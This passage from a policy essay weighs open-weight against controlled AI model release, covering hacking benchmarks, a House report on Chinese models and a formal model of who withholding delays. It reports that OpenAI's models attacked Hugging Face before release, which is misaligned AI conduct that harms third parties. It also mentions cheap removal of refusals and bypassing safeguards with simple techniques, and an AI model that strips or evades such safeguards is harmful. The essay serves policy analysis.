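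The time limit is the strongest part of the order, though it has a loophole in the partner stage. De Mooy would let the developer release the model when the period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their grounds. This would stop a review from dragging on through neglect. But officials would need a legal power suited to this purpose, and lawyers doubt that export controls are suitable. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power, with disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

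The administration has moved in the wrong direction on giving reasons for its decisions. De Mooy writes that, days after the order, it reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing assessments of models. The senators asked for a public explanation of the standards, the legal authority and the appeal process within 30 days. Some findings, such as a working jailbreak, should stay secret. But a developer needs to know what to fix, and officials could at least tell the public how many models they reviewed and how long the reviews took.

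The process is gentler because it is informal, but that also makes it harder to challenge. A customer sued after the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a formal letter ordering it to cut off foreigners. OpenAI agreed to wait when officials asked it to, so its customers had no order to contest. The executive order of 2 June creates no rights enforceable in court. That wording is standard and doesn't block claims under other laws, but a company missing from a partner list would struggle to identify a decision to appeal or the person who made it. A court would also be too slow to help with a 13-day delay. An independent official with the security clearance to see the evidence could hear an appeal within a few days, leaving the courts to deal with longer restrictions.

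## Downloadable models as an escape from dependence on providers

When people run a downloaded model on their own machine, neither the developer nor a government can switch their copy off, so an order like that of 12 June 2026 would not have interrupted their work. The developer can't swap the model for another, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or secretly weaken its answers, as Anthropic planned to do with Fable 5. Prompts stay on the user's machine, which suits a clinic that can't let a provider store records for 30 days. Users can adapt the model in ways such as training it further on local documents or removing refusals that hinder security work.

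### What it takes to run one

The user needs a machine with enough memory to hold the model. Each parameter takes one byte of fast memory at 8-bit precision, or half a byte at the less exact 4-bit precision, and Solaiman and colleagues add about 20% for working space. A model with 20 billion parameters therefore needs about 12 GB at 4-bit precision, which fits on a good laptop. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, for machines with 16 GB.

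The best open models are much larger. Several come from Z.ai, a Chinese company whose newest flagship is GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, even the smaller "Flash" version has 320 billion parameters. It would need about 192 GB of memory at 4-bit precision, more than almost any laptop has. DeepSeek v3 needed eight H200 processors, which together cost about $256,000 in early 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran Z.ai's previous flagship, GLM-5.2, on H200s and newer processors for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

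Electricity costs much less than the hardware. Eight H200s draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, which costs about $27 a day at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a laptop that draws 100 watts for five hours uses 10 cents of electricity.

Most people who want a large open model will therefore rent it from a hosting company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that a hacking test using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Someone would have to run over 5,500 tests at $46 each before a $256,000 machine paid for itself. Renters give up some of the privacy of running the model themselves, and a host can close their account. But they can switch to another host and keep using the same model, which a ChatGPT subscriber can't do.

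Running a model on a laptop takes little skill, because free programs such as LM Studio download it and provide a chat window. But an organisation that runs a large model must manage its own access controls, logs, monitoring and security tests, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. A small clinic that runs its own model to keep its records away from Anthropic could still have them stolen through a badly configured server.

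### How far behind open models are

Testers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They test an open model, find a closed model that performed about as well, and count the time between the two releases. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, then ten attempts to capture the simulated company network it had used to test Mythos Preview. CAISI combined results from many tests into a single score that accounts for each task's difficulty. On its scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

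The newest estimate comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), the main results were that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

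| Tester and subject | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
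| Anthropic, building exploits | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 5 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so open models seem to be catching up, at least in hacking. Mahmood, a witness at a congressional hearing in April 2026, estimated that China's best models were about seven months behind America's overall.

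The gap matters more for some tasks than for others. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on CAISI's graduate-level science questions, against 92.9% for Mythos Preview. When the models had to rewrite whole programs in another language, the scores were 41.7% and 80.1%. A student with questions about chemistry might not notice the difference, but a programmer would. A lag of a given number of months also matters more when progress is fast. If the length of task that models can handle doubled every four months, a model six months behind would handle tasks about 35% as long as those the leading model could handle.

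Models that run on a laptop are further behind. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed test results for over 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. If that continues, in about a year a laptop will be able to run the equivalent of today's 320-billion-parameter model. That would put laptop users very roughly a year and a half behind the best hosted models. Puri warns that developers may tune models to do well on such tests, so the real delay could be longer.

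People whom the filters and vetting schemes exclude can't use the best hosted model for their work, so it is the wrong standard for judging a downloadable one. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it, though it refused most openly malicious requests. An independent researcher who can't get into OpenAI's Daybreak Red could use such a model for an authorised penetration test. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 by arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

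### Howard's argument about power

Jeremy Howard, the Fast.ai researcher who objected to Fable 5's limit on AI research, had made a broader case for open models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a proposal to set safety standards for frontier models and possibly license their developers. He argued as follows:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service.
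2. People with the full model can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so their advantage over everyone else grows.
3. If AI becomes extremely powerful, ambitious groups will get full access anyway. They will train a model for about $100 million, steal one, or take over an organisation that has one.
4. Power then belongs to the rich and the ruthless, and the rest of society lacks the means to defend itself.

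Howard preferred to regulate dangerous uses. He also wanted to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and to secure things an attacker would need, such as laboratories and DNA printers.

Events have supported his claim about full access. Fable 5's limit on AI research didn't apply to Anthropic itself, so it gave the company the kind of advantage he predicted. Andrew Ng made a similar complaint about competition.

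Howard also went too far in calling attempts to control AI "pointless and ineffective". Within about five months, Z.ai nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but Mozilla and others fixed many flaws in that time. He expected that gamers might pool their processors to train open models, but the open models closest to the frontier come from well-funded companies.

His optimism about open access depends on defenders being able to use powerful AI as well as attackers can. He reasons that most people are good and will protect one another if they have it. This argument holds fairly well for software, where one person's patch can protect millions, although maintainers were already struggling to keep up with reported flaws. It holds much less well for biology, because one engineered pathogen could spread before thousands of well-meaning scientists had a vaccine.

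Two of Howard's other claims look weaker now. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, before any customer had them. He also wrote "We have time", and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Less than three years later, Mythos Preview was producing working exploits overnight for people with no security training.

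Howard feared that the European Union's AI Act might effectively ban open models. The final law instead exempts many of them from some documentation duties, unless they pose a "systemic risk", so regulating powerful models doesn't have to end open release. However, open release doesn't end the concentration of power, because it gives people a finished model but not the money and processors to train the next one.

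### How much a release adds to the danger

Whether a release is too dangerous depends partly on what attackers can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing an open model's marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what closed models and existing technology, such as web search, already allow. The assessor names a threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against that increase, and states what remains uncertain. The paper found that most of the earlier misuse studies it reviewed had not made this comparison.

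Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the larger version to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it in biology and hacking. The resulting model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and at most slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would add little risk.

Vonk reports another of Anthropic's tests, in which models tried to take complete control of open-source programs. GLM-5.2 failed all 100 tasks, while GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. No earlier open model had shown comparable skill in Anthropic's tests, and the closed models that had it came with filters or vetting. GLM-5.3 therefore gave a new capability to criminals who lacked access to those closed models.

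Now that GLM-5.3 is available, the next open model with the same skill will have almost no marginal risk. But small increases in risk add up, as they do with jailbreaks. Ten releases that each made attacks 5% more likely to succeed would together make them 63% more likely to. Marginal risk is therefore less useful for judging a series of releases than for judging a single one.

### Why some releases call for caution

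Users can remove an open model's safeguards cheaply. Vonk estimates that this costs about $1,200 for GLM-5.3. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a congressional estimate that cutting the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% costs $4,400. A small criminal group could afford either amount. Many attackers don't need to pay at all, because Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call a free rival dangerous, but the US government's testers also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet.

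AISI stresses that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, because the developer can no longer add a filter, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Z.ai seems to have taken this seriously. It first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is very little time compared with the 90 days that software maintainers customarily get to fix a flaw.

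Small attackers probably gain the most from a release. A state with its own hackers can already build exploits, but a gang without them can now have a model do some of the work. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

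Real attacks have followed, though not necessarily with the most capable models. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks over a few days in September and October. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. It is unclear from their account whether the attacker would have failed without the model.

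GLM-5.3 is also less reliable than its best results suggest. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but behind the leading closed models.

For many other crimes, a weak model may be enough. Puri simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns based on historical cases, and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware with models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre processors, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, provided more computing power than the highest estimate for any campaign. Puri measured only computing power, and notes that nobody has fully proved that such small models can carry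 out the campaigns well enough. If they can, closing the largest models now would do little to stop fraud, because people already have the smaller ones on their laptops.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can make a release safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the subject but performed about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training failed much sooner.

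An important weakness of the filter was that the models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so an attacker with a good library or a search tool could supply some of what the filter had removed. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out the missing facts from the rest of its training.

Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on making pathogens more dangerous and still have a useful general model. But the ability to exploit software comes largely from general coding skill, which is one of the main reasons people want these models. It is fortunate that filtering works better for biology, because that is where a released model, which nobody can recall, could do the most damage.

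### The House report on Chinese models

The two committees' report was mainly about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, examined three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what they found:

- **Airbnb** runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
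- **DoorDash** has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It said that one of them could take six months to replace, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.

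Bot Mutiny cites the committees' figure that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen acknowledged that companies choose Chinese models for their abilities, low cost and adaptability in a July letter to DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

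The chairmen compare this with the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing. A phone company has to send someone up a tower to replace an antenna, while DoorDash says it could change most of its models almost at once. But people can rename a model, modify it and copy it into other products, so buyers may not know they are using it, as happened with Cursor's users.

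Running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk that user data will go to China, as the committees accept, but it doesn't remove flaws in the model itself. The report cites independent research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A company can test for known problems of this kind, but it may miss some.

The chairmen also write that China's models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as hacking. Their evidence is that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview five months later, but five months is hardly different from six. It matters more that GLM-5.3, an open model, has now reached a level Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

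The chairmen made 12 recommendations, and none that the press described would stop individuals from running Chinese models. They want to bar such models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product for buyers. That seems the most useful measure for ordinary customers, because it would expose hidden risks from any country's models. The bans make sense for a power station's controls, but a rule covering all federal contract work could force a small firm to replace a harmless tool that drafts its invoices.

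Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment. She quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who supported the report and expects companies to keep putting lower costs ahead of security. The main published objection came in August, before the report's release, in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In it, industry experts called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have an obvious interest but are probably right about the costs, since low prices are one of the main reasons companies chose these models.

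### Whether dependence ends or moves

A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using that version without Alibaba, but it still depends on someone to make the next one. The House report mentions that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it imposed such restrictions, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind newer models every month.

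Licences can also preserve some of the developer's control. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a condition for companies that sell access to the model and, together with their affiliates, have over $10 billion in revenue within 12 months. They must pass a security review by Z.ai, which decides what the review covers. The condition doesn't affect someone who runs the model privately, but it could affect people who rent it from one of the largest cloud companies.

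People who download a model therefore still depend on developers for new ones, but being cut off becomes a problem gradually rather than in an afternoon. This benefits a hospital or a small business by giving it time to find a replacement. The benefit is greater if several developers in different countries publish good models, because no single government can then cut off the supply of new ones.

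American and European models are also available, though they have often been less capable than the Chinese ones. The licence for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allows commercial use and modification. The French company Mistral released Large 3 and a family of smaller models on similar terms in December 2025. Swiss universities published Apertus in September 2025 along with its training data and methods, so outsiders can inspect how it was made. A hospital worried about hidden behaviour in a model might reasonably choose a weaker one with that much documentation.

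Congress is trying to encourage more American releases of open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote these models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November, two senior House Republicans also urged President Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. This is in tension with the administration's efforts to review the most capable closed models before release, because an American open model good enough to displace GLM-5.3 might have the same dangerous skills, and the government couldn't recall it either.

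### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have considered limiting their own power to restrict private computing. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. Under this law, the state may restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The law also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. New Hampshire lawmakers have proposed adding a similar right to the state constitution.

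Such a law would make it harder for Montana to ban residents from running an open model at home. It doesn't give them a right to obtain a model or the hardware for it, and it doesn't require Anthropic or OpenAI to serve them. It also can't block a valid federal restriction such as an export control. It would not have helped a user in Montana who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

The law may matter more if states try to limit computing power. Puri found that the simulated scams needed less computing than any of the ordinary work they were compared with, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls. A limit low enough to stop the scams would therefore stop that work too, and Montana would struggle to defend it as narrowly tailored. A ban on using AI for fraud would be much easier to defend, because the law protects only lawful uses.

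## A formal model of whom withholding delays

Withholding an AI model delays only the people who can't get something comparable elsewhere. A spy agency might steal a copy, or have the staff and hardware to adapt a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains an encryption library may have to wait for the developer to release it. If the agency gets a comparable model first, the restriction has delayed the defender more than the attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when this happens and whether it is a reason to release.

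### Three groups and four policies

In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers are states, organised criminals and well-funded competitors, which can steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or buy access through intermediaries. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money, and their number grows as access gets easier. Scattered defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect software. They are valuable partly because they know different programs, so together they can check more software than the same number of identical security teams could.

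A developer that already has a dual-use model chooses one of four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the model or vets its users, and doesn't publish the weights.
- **Defenders first:** selected defenders get the model at once, and everyone gets the weights, with safeguards, after a set period (the window).
- **Safeguarded weights:** everyone can download the model at once, with safeguards that an expert can remove.
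- **Minimal limits:** everyone can download the model at once, with few safeguards.

Commey scores each policy by its welfare, which is its benefits to society minus its harms, added up over time. Sophisticated attackers do more harm the further their abilities exceed the defenders'. The harm opportunistic attackers add each year depends on the policy. Publishing the weights also carries a one-time loss, because nobody can recall them.

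### How much access each group gets

Let λ be the rate at which a group finds a substitute while the developer restricts the model. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. Rates for separate routes add up, so an attacker with a rate of 0.30 for theft and 0.65 for a rival's release has a total rate of 0.95.

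Access also counts for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of ρ, something *t* years away counts for e^(−ρt) of what it would be worth today, where e is about 2.718. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, a year's delay reduces the value to about 70%. Access that starts today and never ends is worth 1/ρ, or about 2.86.

The value of a group's access under restriction, A, follows in four steps:

1. A group that finds a substitute after T years has access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ.
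2. T is random, so we need the average of e^(−ρT). Imagine a bell that could ring at any moment, with rate ρ. The chance that it has stayed silent for T years is e^(−ρT), so the average is the chance that the substitute arrives before the bell rings.
3. At every moment, the chances of the two events are in the ratio λ to ρ. The substitute therefore comes first with probability λ/(λ + ρ).
4. Multiplying this by 1/ρ gives A = λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).

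For the attackers, A is 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09. For the defenders, it is 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. A is higher for the attackers at any positive discount rate because they find substitutes faster. If the developer had released the model at once, A would have been about 2.86 for each group. The restriction was aimed at the attackers, but it reduced A by 0.95 for the defenders and by only 0.77 for the attackers.

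### Why faster attackers don't settle the question

The attackers still lost over a quarter of the access they would otherwise have had, which will prevent some attacks. A restriction can therefore reduce total harm even if it favours attackers relative to defenders.

Opportunistic attackers lose far more. They can't steal weights or train their own model, so if their rate is close to zero, a restriction deprives them of nearly all of the 2.86 that release would give them.

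The same capability may also be more useful to one side. An earlier release helps a group at a given date only if the group would otherwise still have no substitute, and the chance of that after *t* years of restriction is e^(−λt). After one year the chance is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, so release would add more to the defenders if both could use the model equally well. But Commey's baseline makes the model somewhat more useful to attackers (1.10 against 0.95), so release adds more to the attackers for about the first seven months and more to the defenders after that. In Commey's more extreme example, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, and release has still added more to the attackers after a year.

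The argument for release is strongest when a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, because restricting the model then does not hinder that state. Even then, release is better only if its yearly gains, minus the harm from new misuse by others, exceed ρ times the one-time loss. If ρ is 0.35 and the one-time loss is 1, the net gain must exceed 0.35 a year.

### When a head start works

Giving defenders the model first creates a real head start only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Call the defenders' deployment rate μ and the length of the window τ. The chance that either deployment or substitution happens within the window is 1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ). By the same reasoning as with the bell, deployment comes first with probability μ/(μ + λ). The chance of a successful head start is therefore

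μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline has μ at 2.5, an average deployment time of just under five months. In a more pessimistic example, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers three months (λ = 4). The formula gives these chances of success:

| Window | Baseline (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast attackers (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine weeks | 0.33 | 0.06 |
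| Six months | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| One year | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 0.72 | 0.11 |

After the first year, a longer window hardly helps in either case. Faster deployment helps much more. If the slow defenders worked twice as fast, their chance over a year would rise from 0.11 to about 0.20. Project Glasswing had run for about nine weeks when Fable 5 went on sale.

The formula treats deployment speed as fixed, which may make long windows look better than they are, since chosen defenders might slow down if they know they have two years. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studied a similar problem, how long to keep a software flaw secret while the vendor writes a patch. It found that vendors typically patch later than is best for society, and that a shorter secret period pushes them to patch sooner.

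Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about head starts. They model a week-by-week race in which an attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. They estimate that with Mythos Preview, each side has a 31% chance of finding the flaw in a given week. The attacker then has a 26% chance each week of building the exploit. The defender has a 31% chance each week of writing the patch and a 37% chance of completing the tests, and shipping takes a week. A step with a 31% weekly chance takes 1/0.31 weeks on average, so the attacker needs about 7 weeks and the defender about 10. An attacker who has only Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks.

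If both sides get Mythos Preview at the same time, the attacker usually finishes first, but a head start for the defender reverses the order. In the full simulation, with two flaws at once, the best head start was 24 weeks. For each of the four model upgrades that Landolt and colleagues tested, some head start was better than none in at least 80% of runs.

The 24 weeks shouldn't be taken literally, because the best window falls to 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two and depends on a penalty for delay that the researchers chose. They also had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the weekly chances from published tests. The larger difference from Commey is that their attackers can't get the better model until the developer releases it. Commey lets attackers find a substitute during the window, which is why a head start can fail however long it lasts.

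### Results at the baseline

In Commey's baseline, defenders first comes out best, with a window of 1.72 years. The scores are negative because harms outweigh benefits under every policy, so only the differences between them matter. Working through Commey's equations splits each score into its parts:

| Policy | Wider benefits | Harm from the capability gap | Opportunistic misuse | One-time loss and cost of delay | Welfare |
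|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders first | 0.75 | −1.04 | −0.40 | −0.38 | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded weights | 0.97 | −1.03 | −0.67 | −0.38 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.23 | −1.62 | −0.07 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Minimal limits | 1.14 | −0.81 | −1.77 | −0.52 | −1.955 |

Controlled access nearly eliminates opportunistic misuse, but it leaves too many defenders without the model. Minimal limits give defenders the model but allow too much opportunistic misuse. A defenders-first policy is only slightly better than safeguarded weights. Its best window is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so the result is weak evidence for a window of any particular length.

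Safeguards are worth having in this calculation, even though sophisticated attackers remove them and lose nothing. Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. On these assumptions, they prevent about 0.38 units of misuse a year, and weaker defence offsets about 0.08 of that.

The wider benefits, which include privacy, competition, local control and continued service, determine which policy wins. If every policy brought only the benefits of controlled access, controlled access would win with −1.46, against −1.57 for defenders first with the longest window allowed. The baseline case for release therefore depends on people gaining something substantial from having the model on their own terms, as well as on security.

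The ranking also depends on how quickly attackers find substitutes. Controlled access would rank above safeguarded weights if sophisticated attackers took about three years on average to find a substitute instead of one, though a defenders-first policy would still rank above both. Such a threshold doesn't always exist, because if opportunistic misuse is bad enough, controlled access is better than open release however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

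These scores all measure what is good for society, which may differ from what is good for the developer. A company that sells access keeps its revenue and its hold on customers whether or not the restriction gives defenders any useful time. A company that publishes weights can win users from a competitor while other people bear the harm from misuse. Commey concludes that a developer's own ranking of the policies is a poor guide to which ones are best for society.

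### Results across 2,048 settings

Commey tested how far the results depend on the baseline by varying 13 of the inputs together and comparing the policies at 2,048 settings spread across the chosen ranges. Safeguarded weights did best at 43.6% of the settings, defenders first at 31.3%, controlled access at 18.3% and minimal limits at 6.8%.

These shares depend on how widely Commey drew the ranges, and they are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each setting is. A critic and a supporter of open release could therefore both quote the model accurately by choosing different ranges. With narrower ranges, controlled access came out best in only 7.7% of the settings. With wider ones, it came out best in 32.3%, almost as many as safeguarded weights at 33.4%.

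Although the model began as an argument about delay, its results depended more on how many amateurs release would enable and how much open access benefited everyone else than on how quickly attackers found substitutes. Controlled access was the better choice in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the wider benefits of release grew, but only from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters for attackers' substitution.

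### Weaknesses of the model

Commey states that the parameter values are illustrative assumptions. The 0.95, 0.70 and 62% figures are not based on data. The model can show which assumptions an argument needs, but not whether a real release would be good or bad.

Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. Often they don't, because a public release such as GLM-5.3 reaches both at once. This doesn't change A for either group, but it shortens the time that attackers have the capability while defenders lack it, which is when attackers do the most damage. Suppose every substitute defenders find is a public release that attackers can use on the same day, and attackers keep their total rate of 0.95. The score for controlled access then improves from −1.46 to about −1.35. The baseline ranking stays the same, but assuming independence makes restriction look somewhat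 worse than it is.

The constant rate is also unrealistic because it gives attackers the same chance of finding a substitute in the first month as in the tenth, whereas rival developers tend to catch up after a fairly predictable lag. A predictable lag helps defenders. At the baseline deployment rate, they have a 71% chance of finishing first if a substitute arrives after exactly six months, but only a 55% chance of doing so within a one-year window if it arrives at a random time that averages six months.

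In the formal model, capability is all-or-nothing, so a substitute is either adequate or useless, but real substitutes can be adequate for some tasks and not others. AISI found that the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier on short hacking tasks, but did worse on a simulated company network than a weaker closed model released seven months before it. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, outperformed GLM-5.2 in British and American government tests but could not complete the hardest levels of exploit building. Such models give an attacker a substitute for some of what the developer is withholding, and a single λ can't represent that partial substitution.

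The most serious weakness is the treatment of catastrophe. Commey enters the loss from publishing an AI model that can't be recalled as a number, 0.38 with safeguards and 0.52 with few. If the loss with safeguards were about 1.2 instead, controlled access would beat every other policy at the baseline, but even Commey's widest ranges stop at 0.90. Someone who thinks an AI model could help start a pandemic would choose a far higher figure, and nothing in the formal model justifies one figure over another. The discount rate, which Commey never varies, also gives later harms little weight. At 0.35 a year, ordinary misuse ten years from now counts for about 3% of the same misuse today, though the weights will still be in circulation.

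### When publishing helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked a related question about research papers. Publishing a dangerous finding helps attackers only if they wouldn't have discovered it anyway and can apply it. It helps defenders only if they didn't already know about it, a good defence exists, and they can spread that defence with reasonable effort and expense.

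Software flaws usually meet the conditions for defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. These conditions are much harder to meet in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace locks by hand all over the world. Some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine despite decades of work. A uranium centrifuge design doesn't help defenders build better bunkers.

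Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against adopting the norms of openness used in computer security, because much misuse of AI exploits the way people live rather than a software flaw. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases.

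Commey's equations give the same answer when no defence exists. If the model gives defenders no benefit and every other baseline value stays the same, controlled access scores highest, at about −2.79, compared with −3.02 for defenders first and −3.63 for safeguarded weights. Attackers find substitutes as quickly as before, but defenders' faster access no longer offsets any of the harm. A head start for defenders therefore makes more sense for a model that finds software flaws than for one that designs pathogens, unless defenders can use the pathogen model to develop vaccines and get them to people in time.

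Even for software, publication favours defenders less clearly than it did in 2020. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so keeping the details secret until a patch is ready gives less protection. Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that turning a published patch into an exploit now takes hours instead of days or weeks.

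Shevlane and Dafoe also explain which attackers gain most from publication. The least capable can't use a finding, and the most capable would have made it themselves, so those in between gain most. Who falls in between depends on what the developer publishes. A paper describing an idea mainly helps experts, whereas finished weights help people who couldn't afford to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn against judging a release only by its effect on hostile states, which are the hardest to hold back. Including opportunistic attackers in Commey's welfare model serves the same purpose.

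The two works differ on whether to count what rivals will do. Commey includes rivals' releases in λ, so a developer that expects a competitor to publish soon has less reason to hold back. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out and ask which decision a researcher would want the whole field to make. Commey's approach better predicts the effect of one company's decision. But if every company reasons that way, each can publish because the others will, and the field ends up with a release that none of them would have chosen alone. A regulator who can bind all the developers should therefore follow Shevlane and Dafoe, while a single company also has to consider what its restraint would achieve.

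### Which quantities someone could measure

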